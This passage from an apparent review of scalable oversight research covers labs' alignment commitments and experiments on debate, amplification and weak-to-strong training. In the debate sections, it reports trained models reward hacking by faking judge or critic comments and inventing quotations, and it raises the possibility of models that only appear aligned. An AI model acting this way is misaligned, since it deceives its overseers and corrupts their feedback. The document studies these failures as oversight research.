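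This commitment meant that OpenAI could not simply declare success. Leike told Filan (2023), in episode 24 of Filan's podcast, that people easily convince themselves of what they have an incentive to believe, and that his team was not independent of OpenAI, so others had to assess its work. But the community has no procedure for reaching a verdict, and OpenAI did not say whose doubts would count. Leike himself said that researchers disagreed a lot about how hard the problem was.

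Leike also described how this could go wrong. In his example, a company has a system that would earn a billion dollars a week, and most people there think it is probably aligned. A few experts are still worried, so the company keeps waiting, week after week, while its tests remain inconclusive and the commercial pressure grows. He thought the solution was to get much better at measuring alignment. Agreeing on a passing mark in advance would also help, because it is hard to negotiate one while forgoing a billion dollars a week.

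Google DeepMind uses the term "amplified oversight" for much the same family of methods. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define its goal as feedback as good as a human overseer could give if she understood all of the AI system's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. The definition is clear, but nobody can observe that ideal overseer's verdict, so experimenters can measure how far a method falls short of it only on questions with known answers.

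### What they would do if the work fell short

OpenAI also wrote in its footnote that, if it did not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would let it and the community "plan appropriately". Leike was firmer when Filan asked what would happen if models became capable enough but the alignment work missed its target. He answered that OpenAI would have to tell the public, and would then look for more time or change its approach, depending on the state of the world.

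He also gave two interim milestones. By mid-2025 he wanted a good sense of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and by mid-2026 he wanted that researcher mostly finished, if models were capable enough. He thought slow progress in AI would excuse a delay because it would also make the problem less urgent. That is fair, but the first milestone depended on whether the team felt confident in its techniques. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, before either date.

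Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible but enough research can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic said its role in the pessimistic scenario would be to provide as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to warn the world's institutions so that they could try to stop the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less pessimistic case, it might support a halt while research continued.

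This promise goes well beyond dropping a research method, and keeping it would be very expensive for a company that sells AI models. But Anthropic wrote only that the failure of safety techniques would be a key indicator of the pessimistic scenario, without saying how many would have to fail or how badly. It was working on several at once, including debate and other forms of scalable oversight, and described its plans as short-term bets that it was ready to change. This is a sensible way to do research, but it means that if debate failed, the obvious response would be to try something else, and Anthropic could do this many times before concluding that the problem had no solution.

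Anthropic also admitted that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If its work on oversight went well, it expected to produce models that appeared aligned even on very hard tests. Such models could be safe or could be deceiving everyone. It hoped to tell these cases apart through interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The company therefore said in advance that success in scalable oversight would not be enough to show it was in the optimistic scenario. It said it should assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

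Shah and colleagues offer a procedure for finding failures, the alignment stress test, in which a team tries to show that one of the assumptions in a safety plan is false. If the team succeeds, the developer has reason not to rely on that assumption. Shah and colleagues are less strict about the possibility that human judges are systematically biased even on simple questions, in which case they suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it. That may work, but they do not say how much bias would be too much to correct. They describe their approach as exploratory and expect it to change with new evidence.

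### The 20 per cent pledge

OpenAI's one numerical commitment was to dedicate, over four years, 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to aligning superintelligence. Leike told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that the secured compute included what OpenAI had ordered as well as what it could already use. He also said that the 20 per cent was for work on alignment and not necessarily for his team, since other teams might be better at running a method on a large scale.

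One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never explained how to calculate even the 20 per cent figure. If the company had 100 units of computing capacity, the pledge could mean 20 units in each of the four years, or five units a year. It could also mean one or two units a year for three years and the rest in the fourth, in which case nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the pledge until near the end. Fortune's sources said that the team never got close to 20 per cent.

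The pledge was also not tied to results. OpenAI could have used all the promised compute without learning whether its methods worked, and it named no finding that would lead it to move compute from one method to another. Leike expected that a good plan would get the team even more compute.

### Standards of proof and stopping rules

These statements contain two kinds of commitment. A standard of proof bars a developer from treating a problem as solved until researchers have shown that it is. A stopping rule ends a line of work, or shrinks its budget, if a particular result occurs. The table grades the main statements on the same four questions as before. The grades don't cover safety policies the companies have adopted since.

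| Statement | Kind | Observable result? | Threshold? | Date? | Consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues: findings never useful with today's models | Weak stopping rule | Yes | None | None | Loose: "not on the right track" |
| Burns and colleagues: realistic tests, scalable methods, scientific understanding | Standard of proof | Partly | None | None | None |
| OpenAI: convince the research community | Standard of proof | Partly | None | Mid-2027 | Loose: plan appropriately; Leike added telling the public |
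| Anthropic: safety techniques fail | Stopping rule without a trigger | Partly | None | None | Publish the evidence and sound the alarm |
| Shah and colleagues, in their extended abstract: stress tests and safety cases | Standard of proof | Partly | None | None | Loose: do not rely on a failed assumption |

The difference matters most when results are mixed. Suppose weak-to-strong training works on half of the tasks researchers try. Under a standard of proof, a developer should not trust it with a dangerous model, and researchers should keep working on it. The same would be true if it worked on a tenth of the tasks. With only a standard of proof, researchers could therefore continue with a method after any number of mixed results.

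The commitment about when to rely on a method is still more important than the one about when to stop funding it. A developer's reliance on a method that does not work could be catastrophic, whereas funding such a method for too long wastes money and researchers' time. But that waste is serious when time is short, and OpenAI had given itself only four years.

### Was it too early to name a number?

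This vagueness has a reasonable defence. In 2023 nobody knew what a PGR of 0.5 on questions about common sense implied for the safety of a superhuman system, so any threshold would have been partly arbitrary. A strict rule might also have ended work on a good idea too early. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, ordinary training recovered only about 25 per cent of the gap on language tasks. Rewarding the student for confidence raised this to nearly 80 per cent. A funder who had promised to drop the method if it recovered less than 50 per cent might have done so just before this improvement.

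The risk of stopping too early is a good argument for a lenient rule, but it doesn't justify having no rule. A funder could wait until researchers have made several serious attempts to fix a method, and then reduce the funding instead of ending it.

The claim that numbers were premature is harder to accept, because Burns and colleagues already drew conclusions from numbers. When they trained models to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. They took results like this as evidence that RLHF would probably scale poorly without further work. They evidently thought a tenth was too low, so they could have stated what would be high enough before the next round of experiments. Because they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, they also kept GPT-4 and about half of the language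 tasks out of that process, a precaution similar in spirit to pre-registration.

Shah and colleagues use thresholds elsewhere in the same plan. To guard against misuse of a model, they define levels of dangerous capability and tie each to a score on a set of tests, although the link between test scores and real harm is uncertain there too. Oversight is harder in one respect, because it must eventually work where nobody can check the answers, and arguably no one can yet set a threshold for that. But researchers can set one for experiments in which the answers are known.

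OpenAI has the weakest claim to this defence because it set a deadline and a budget for a problem that it said needed scientific breakthroughs. It could also have set a checkpoint. For example, it could have committed to moving part of the compute for weak-to-strong training to another method unless, by mid-2025, the training recovered half of the gap in predicting people's preferences with a teacher and student four orders of magnitude apart.

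## What have experiments on debate and amplification found?

Debate has usually helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text that the judges could not read. When judges can see the whole problem, the outcome depends heavily on the models, the rules and what debate is compared with. Several experiments from 2026 partly explain this, and in one of them debate improved a model's training on mathematics. There is much less evidence on amplification, and it is older.

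### Debate up to 2024

Parrish and colleagues ran the first experiments with human readers in 2022, using QuALITY, a set of hard comprehension questions about long passages. People wrote arguments for the right answer and for a wrong one, and judges who had too little time to read the whole passage read both arguments before answering. The arguments did not make the judges significantly more accurate, and adding a second round, of counter-arguments, did not help either.

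A year later, Michael and colleagues found a clear benefit from debate on questions from the same source. Their judges could see only the passages that the debaters quoted, and were right 84 per cent of the time after debates, against 74 per cent after consultancy. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between AI models made judges more accurate, again with the text hidden from the judge. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, against 60 per cent without any arguments, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, against 48. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which was encouraging because training debaters to win should make them more persuasive.

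Some of these gains may come from the debaters' quotations rather than their arguments, since a judge can learn about the story from a quotation even if the debater's reasoning is poor. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on such questions shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Kenton and colleagues found the same pattern across a wider range of tasks in 2024. Debate still beat consultancy on mathematics, logic and science questions, but by less than on the reading tasks. Compared with a judge who answered alone, debate helped where text was hidden and had no consistent benefit elsewhere.

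### Amplification

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned the tasks without seeing correct answers to the full questions, and needed modestly more training than a model that did see them. But a hand-written program split up the questions, so the experiment did not test whether people can do this.

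In an experiment published in 2020, Ought had people write short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant then judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. The group caught some of the bad arguments because a step looked implausible. However, participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

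Disagreement about single steps is a serious problem for a scheme that combines many of them. If people judge each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will judge every step of a five-step argument correctly only 59 per cent of the time. Better instructions and several judges per step might help, and Ought expected such improvements. Nobody has published a large experiment showing that people can reliably split the kind of question a reviewer would ask about a research report and then combine the answers.

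Bowman and colleagues got a better result in 2022 with a much simpler setup. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant answered test questions more accurately than either the people or the assistant alone. This is a good sign for human oversight in general, but the experiment did not test amplification because participants did not have to break questions into parts systematically.

### When does a critic help?

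Elasky and colleagues looked for a condition that predicts when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A weaker judge labelled a model's solution correct or incorrect after hearing from a critic, another copy of the same model. They compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

The judge's score was its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If a judge approves all 100 solutions when only 80 are correct, its accuracy is 80 per cent, but its macro-F1 is only about 44 per cent because it never catches a mistake.

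Debate raised the score relative to consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gain was 14.0 percentage points when Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B on programming problems. On abstract visual puzzles, it was 14.0 points when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15.7 when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6. The programming gain is less certain. It fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, mainly because the judge then did better after consultancy. In the other two pairings, both on programming, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

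In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right solutions as before. This is more useful for training than rejecting fewer right solutions would be, because approving a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions as correct or incorrect, and if the judge checks what the critic says. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at finding them, but debate failed in two of them, so that advantage is not enough. In those two pairings, the critic was about as good at classifying solutions as a judge who saw only the solution.

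The judges in those pairings also did less of their own checking when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. The smaller gpt-oss model had done its own checking in 82 per cent of these after consultancy but 31 per cent after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 67 to 53 per cent. In the successful pairings, the share after debate was above 90 per cent.

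*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a success and a failure. In the successful case, a program had to decide whether a tree of a given size could have subtree sizes that added up to a given total, but its test was too weak. The critic stated the correct minimum and gave an example with three nodes, where the total must be at least five but the program would accept a total of three. The judge worked through the example and rejected the program, which it had approved without the critic.

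In the failure, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic reported the error. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly included a special rule for zero in the program, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The critic had given the judge everything it needed, so a stronger critic might not have helped.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later rebuttals left the judges' verdicts unchanged in 94 to 99 per cent of cases in the successful pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later version of the post, adds evidence from mathematics and still finds no benefit from rebuttals. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on a long exchange to narrow a large disagreement down to something the judge can check. The experiment supports showing a judge one independent criticism more than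 it supports debate as proposed in 2018.

Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings support a hypothesis but do not establish a law. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show that each one matters separately. The successful judges were also more capable in general. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that a critic from the judge's own model family might miss the same errors as the judge, and the researchers planned to test this with critics from other families.

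Another limit is that the judge's score in the successful pairings was within three points of the critic's own, so the judge had in effect learned the critic's opinion. This works if the critic is trying to be right. In this experiment, the critic was free to agree with the solution and had not been rewarded in training for misleading the judge.

### Is judge accuracy the right thing to measure?

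Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that most debate experiments have measured the wrong thing. If a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the model earns its reward by being believed. What matters for honesty is therefore how much more it earns by arguing for a true answer than for a false one. They call this the agent score difference (ASD):

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. If p(true) is 0.8 and p(false) is 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29.

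The credulous judge from the first section, who believes whatever the model says, would give 1 in both runs, so the ASD would be 0 regardless of the judge's accuracy.

In a debate where two identical debaters speak at the same time, the two measures are equivalent, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side one is scoring. The difference between the measures matters when comparing debate with consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave 100 primary-school mathematics questions to GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a variant of the ASD that runs from −2 to 2. Consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, far below the 1.24 for a judge answering alone. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42. On this evidence, a judge is easier to mislead with consultancy than with no help, so debate's wide margin over consultancy is weak evidence for debate. Its lead over the unaided judge was much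 smaller.

The argument is convincing for the claim that debate helps in training. It matters less to a reviewer who only wants to know whether a report is right, because accuracy is the natural measure for that purpose. The ASD also relies on a model that lies because a researcher told it to, and it may do so less skilfully than one that learned to lie from experience. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an average can hide the rare failures that would matter most with a very capable system.

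### Letting the models change their minds

A debater with an assigned answer has to keep defending it even if the other side has a better argument. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, compared this kind of debate with a cooperative procedure called disagreement resolution. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the cooperative procedure, the models look for the claim their disagreement depends on, and either can adopt the other's answer after each exchange. A weaker judge reads the discussion and decides which answer is right.

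The judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2 per cent with debate. When the two models argued separately, without seeing each other's arguments, the judges were right 57.0 per cent of the time. One of the two models was always right, so choosing between them at random would have given about 50 per cent. On average, these judges therefore did no better with debate than by guessing, and in eight of the twelve combinations of models and question sets they did worse with debate than with separate arguments.

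This is a bad result for debate but only a modest one for disagreement resolution. The two models ended in agreement on at least 96 per cent of questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer almost every time, so the models largely determined the answers. If she had always accepted the answer of the more accurate model in each pair, without any discussion, she would have been right on 64.6 per cent of the questions.

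Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are broadly honest and follow their instructions. They say both procedures are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest, and that two models may agree on a wrong answer. The procedure could be useful to someone who has reason to trust the models she consults, but oversight has to work when she doesn't know whether to trust them. Its advantage over debate also disappeared with a stronger judge, GPT-4, which did slightly better with debate.

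### Debate as a training signal

Researchers at Anthropic tried training models to debate in 2023, but this did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reported the first success. Judges answered reading questions about text hidden from them more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training consultants to persuade did not improve judges' accuracy. The experiment showed that training debaters can help a judge, but it did not show that debate gives a better training signal than a judge alone.

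In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human rater, to train a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the answer was correct. The model being trained, or solver, was rewarded according to the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write criticisms, and its reward as critic was the share of votes against the solver. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

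Without the critic, the solver soon began *reward hacking*, which means exploiting the judge's errors to earn reward without doing the task better. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to fake comments from the judge or a critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

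With the critic, the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed roughly constant for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7 per cent, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without debate. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. A developer without an answer key could not see when accuracy had peaked, so would not know when to stop training.

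It is the most important positive result for debate so far, but it calls for caution. The figures combine three training runs without debate and four with it, while the ceiling comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate's peak was really higher, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same question as independent. Debate also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it does not easily explain the higher peak.

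The method also worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's criticisms. In early runs these grew longer and longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long texts. A limit of 50 to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict it. They could check that their limit worked because they had the right answers, which a developer training on research reports would not have.

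A side experiment by Kenton and colleagues supports Elasky and colleagues' account. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to say whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. Knowing that a solution is wrong and convincing a weak judge that it is wrong are separate skills, and the judge may limit how much the second can improve.

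They also told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overcame this instruction both with and without debate, so the test provides little evidence about the value of debate itself. An instruction is also much easier to override than a goal that a model has learned and is trying to hide.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues, used a substitute for reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A debater writes several versions of its answer or argument and submits the one the judge finds most convincing. With ten versions, accuracy rose by 20 to 40 per cent on some tasks, which suggests that the substitute applies real optimization pressure. In settings where the debater began to exploit the judge's mistakes, adding rounds of debate reduced this.

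Results are less encouraging for prover-estimator debate, the theoretical answer to obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou tried it with language models trained by reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks whose answers they could check. They designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a misalignment of incentives. One trial cannot refute the theory, since the models may have been too weak to play well, but the protocol has not yet succeeded in practice.

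### Do people judge better than models?

Most of the recent experiments used models as judges, because people are slow and expensive. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026 by Carro and colleagues, used both people and models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar technologies, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair was about whether airlines ever flew supersonic aircraft. For each pair, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the true statement and another argued for the false one. The judges chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate, and chose again afterwards.

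After a debate, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while the accuracy of judges who had a consultant fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but those judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and still got more than four answers in ten wrong. Another group read a debate and then answered a related question with 58.4 per cent accuracy, which was not significantly better than guessing. The debate and consultancy groups ended about nine points apart, which could be chance with roughly a hundred people in each.

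Combining several people's answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not raise accuracy further. Individual judges who were very sure after a debate were right about three-quarters of the time.

The results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, which could be chance. The researchers also told some models to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4 was wrong slightly more often after debate.

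Carro and colleagues say that a narrow capability gap may partly explain the mixed results, because several AI judges were nearly as capable as the debaters. That is plausible for judges such as Claude Sonnet 4, which had already learned most of the facts and had little room to improve. It cannot explain the result for Gemma, which was much weaker than the debaters and did worst of all. The task also tested knowledge of facts more than reasoning, and no independent experts had checked the statements.

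### Which results conflict?

The table compares the main experiments. The last column shows whether each result is evidence about whether the method helps in the test itself or as a training signal. None of the experiments tests a system far above human ability.

| Study | Gap | Judge | Comparison | Result | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | Too little time to read the text | People | No arguments | No significant gain | Test |
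| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Hidden text | People | Consultancy | 84% against 74% | Test |
| Khan and colleagues (2024) | Hidden text | People and weaker models | No arguments | 88% against 60%; 76% against 48% | Test |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Weaker judge; some hidden text | Models | Consultancy; judge alone | Beat consultancy; mixed against judge alone | Test |
| Ought (2020), on amplification | Each person sees one step | People | None | Caught some false arguments; much disagreement | Test |
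| Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2025) | Weaker judge without a calculator | GPT-4o-mini | Judge alone | ASD of 1.37–1.42 against 1.24 | Training, indirectly |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | 9 to 50 points in solo accuracy | Models | Open consultancy | Gains of 7 to 16 points in three pairings, none in two | Test |
| Jiang and colleagues (2026) | Judge much weaker on the chosen questions | Small models | Separate arguments | Debate 49.2%, separate 57.0%, cooperation 62.1% | Test |
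| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | About 8 points by the end of training | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Training with the judge alone | Peak of 74.7% against 72.6%; less reward hacking | Training |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Non-experts; weaker models | People and models | Before the debate; consultancy | People 41.3% to 57.6%; models mixed | Test |

Some of these results look contradictory only because the studies had different designs. Parrish and colleagues let their judges look at the text and kept the debates short, whereas Michael and colleagues made their judges rely entirely on quotations. The studies also used different baselines, so the sizes of their gains are not comparable.

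The evidence on rebuttals is also fairly consistent. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added nothing, and Kenton and colleagues at first found the same in training. But when Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning at length, letting the solver reply to the critic made the judge more reliable and the solver more accurate. Without that reply, the critic had learned to invent quotations, and the judge often believed it. Rebuttals may therefore matter mainly when the judge is too weak to check the first criticism, or when training has taught the critic to bluff. Elasky and colleagues used capable judges in their successful pairings and did no training, so they would have missed both effects.

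The experiments disagree more seriously about whether debate helps weak judges most. Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that extra rounds helped more when the judge was weaker, as proponents would hope, but Jiang and colleagues found that weak judges did no better than chance. Three of the 2026 studies included judges with about four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and debate did not beat the comparison on average for those judges in any of the three. A judge may need some minimum ability to check a claim, as Elasky and colleagues suggest, and below that threshold a wider gap in ability between judge and debaters may only make the judge easier to fool. People may well be above the threshold for many questions, but the evidence from human judges without hidden text consists mainly of one modest improvement.

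Experiments directly conflict on whether the critic needs training. Gould and colleagues found that improving the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training the solver against a fixed critic did no better than training it without one, and they concluded that solver and critic must learn together. The difference may come from the tasks, or from the methods, since choosing the best of several attempts puts much less pressure on a judge than thousands of training steps do. If a fixed critic is enough, a developer could use one that she has already tested, but if the critic has to keep learning, its incentive to mislead the judge grows along with its skill. Kenton and colleagues report that in another team's concurrent experiment, on easier mathematics problems, the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

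## What have experiments on weak-to-strong training found?

Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels nearly always outperform their teachers, at least on tasks with short answers that an experimenter can mark. The size of the gain varies greatly by task, and most attempts to increase it have worked in one setting and failed in another. In 2026, AI agents raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) to 0.97 on one dataset, but one of their methods then made no measurable difference to a production model. A PGR of 1 means that the strong model does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

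### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues took models from the GPT-4 family that had only learned to predict text and trained them further on three kinds of task. The first was answering questions with two possible answers, converted from 22 language datasets on subjects such as common sense, ethics and sentiment. The second was solving chess puzzles by giving the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

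| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Effect of a wider gap | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rises with the size of the student | Rewarding the student for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% with small gaps | Falls | Teaching in several small steps |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change | Extra training on the conversations |

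The chess results are the most worrying for the method's intended use, because the benefit shrank as the gap between supervisor and student widened. Burns and colleagues tried crossing a wide gap in small steps, using two intermediate models so that each model labelled data for one slightly larger than itself. This helped considerably in chess, only slightly on language questions, and not at all in reward modelling.

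In the chess experiments, some students with very weak teachers played worse than the same model did with no further training. The PGR compares a student with its teacher, so it can't show whether the teaching did more harm than good.

Burns and colleagues left open the question of why reward modelling gave the worst results. When they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without telling it which replies people preferred, the PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points. This suggests that the student had lacked a clear enough notion of a good reply for the teacher's labels to elicit. Students also began to copy the teacher's errors before they had seen all the training data once. Stopping training at the best moment added about five points, but finding that moment required the correct labels. The two measures together brought the PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent.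 Even that may be an overestimate, since some of the replies came from people or stronger models and could have taught the student something its teacher did not know.

Burns and colleagues also tested training on labels for only the easy questions, which a weak supervisor can get right. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the rest, but models trained on easy chess puzzles did no better on the hardest puzzles than models with no further training.

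### When does a student outgrow its teacher?

How well the student performs depends on the kind of mistakes its teacher makes as well as their number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors. The student averaged out random errors and became much more accurate than its labels, but it barely improved on the teacher when it could reproduce the errors exactly. A developer who knows only that her raters are right 80 per cent of the time therefore can't predict how well the method will work.

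The student's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, also affects whether it outperforms its teacher. For *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used copies of two open models saved at hundreds of points during pre-training. They trained each copy on labels from a smaller model, the teacher, for which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. Roughly the first 15 of 154 copies of one model, Pythia-6.9B, failed to beat the teacher. Later copies beat it, but the improvement then levelled off.

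Yao and colleagues also analysed a simplified mathematical model of the process. If pre-training has brought the student close enough to the right answer, its expected error stays below a weighted average of two terms, apart from a remainder that vanishes in very large models:

limit on error = c × starting error + (1 − c) × floor

The weight c shrinks as training goes on, so the floor comes to dominate. The floor includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is the teacher's bias and μ measures how strongly the training task pulls the student towards the truth. Doubling the teacher's bias quadruples this term, and longer training does not remove it. The model treats pre-training as finding one main direction in random data, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but gives little indication of the size of the effect in a real system. Its results agree with *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong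 Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study that traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective and warns against training for too long.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) shows that the labels do more than draw out what the student already knows, which is the usual explanation of these gains. The researchers sorted questions by whether the weak teacher got them right and whether a strong model trained on correct labels did. The teacher's students behaved more like the strong model than like the teacher, but they also learned some things that only the teacher knew. A high PGR may therefore come partly from the teacher and student knowing different things, which would help less with a system that already knows everything its supervisor does.

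### Improvements that did not carry over

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment in 2024 with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to teach Llama 3 8B. The student beat its teacher on 21 of the 25 language datasets. On the other four, every model was almost perfect, so there was almost no room for improvement. These results are good evidence that the basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models or data.

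The group was much less successful at increasing the effect. Having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels gave no consistent gain. Reading answers directly from the student's internal activity worked poorly on many datasets. Rewarding confidence, which had brought OpenAI's largest student to nearly 80 per cent, beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI had also seen little benefit from rewarding confidence when the gap between the models was small. But they mean that the most impressive figure from 2023 holds for one kind of task at one range of model sizes.

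EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That may be true of the language questions, but it seems less likely for preferences between chatbot replies, where later work recovered far more of the gap than ordinary training did.

Attempts to discard the teacher's bad labels have also had mixed results. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the teacher was most confident in, which helped when about 60 per cent of its labels were right but not when 70 to 80 per cent were. EleutherAI dropped the tenth of the data on which the student's internal activity disagreed most with the teacher, and got worse results than with no filtering. *Trust Functions* (2026) presents a method for learning when to trust the teacher. It claims that the method loses almost nothing compared with training on correct labels, but describes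 a persistent gap in earlier work.

### Large percentages of small gaps

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines debate with weak-to-strong training. Two copies of the strong model debate each question, and a weak teacher reads the debate, both while it learns from correct labels and when it labels data for the student. Four teachers do this with different debates, and the student learns from the average of their labels. Each teacher was Qwen-7B and the student was Qwen-14B, which is only twice as large.

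The table gives accuracy in per cent. The teacher's score is for a teacher that saw no debates.

| Dataset | Teacher | Student, ordinary training | Student, with debate | Ceiling | PGR, ordinary | PGR, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
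| AnthropicHH (preferences) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Debate raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, which is less impressive than the last two columns suggest. The gap between teacher and ceiling was never more than 3.9 points, so small changes in accuracy became large changes in PGR. The problem is clearest in the preference dataset, where PGR doubled even though all the models scored about 50 per cent on questions with two possible answers. Guessing would give the same score, so even the ceiling model had apparently learned almost nothing.

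An error in the student's score changes the PGR by that error divided by the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling. If the teacher scores 78, the student scores 79 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.5, and a one-point error in the student's score would move it to 0 or 1. If the ceiling were 98, the same error would move the PGR by only 0.05.

Larger tests reduce the noise, but halving the gap quadruples the number of questions needed. With a two-point gap, measuring the PGR with a standard error of 0.1 requires measuring the student's accuracy with a standard error of 0.2 points, which takes about 41,000 questions. With a 20-point gap, about 400 are enough. These figures ignore noise in the other two scores and chance differences between training runs, though some of the noise cancels out when all three models take the same test.

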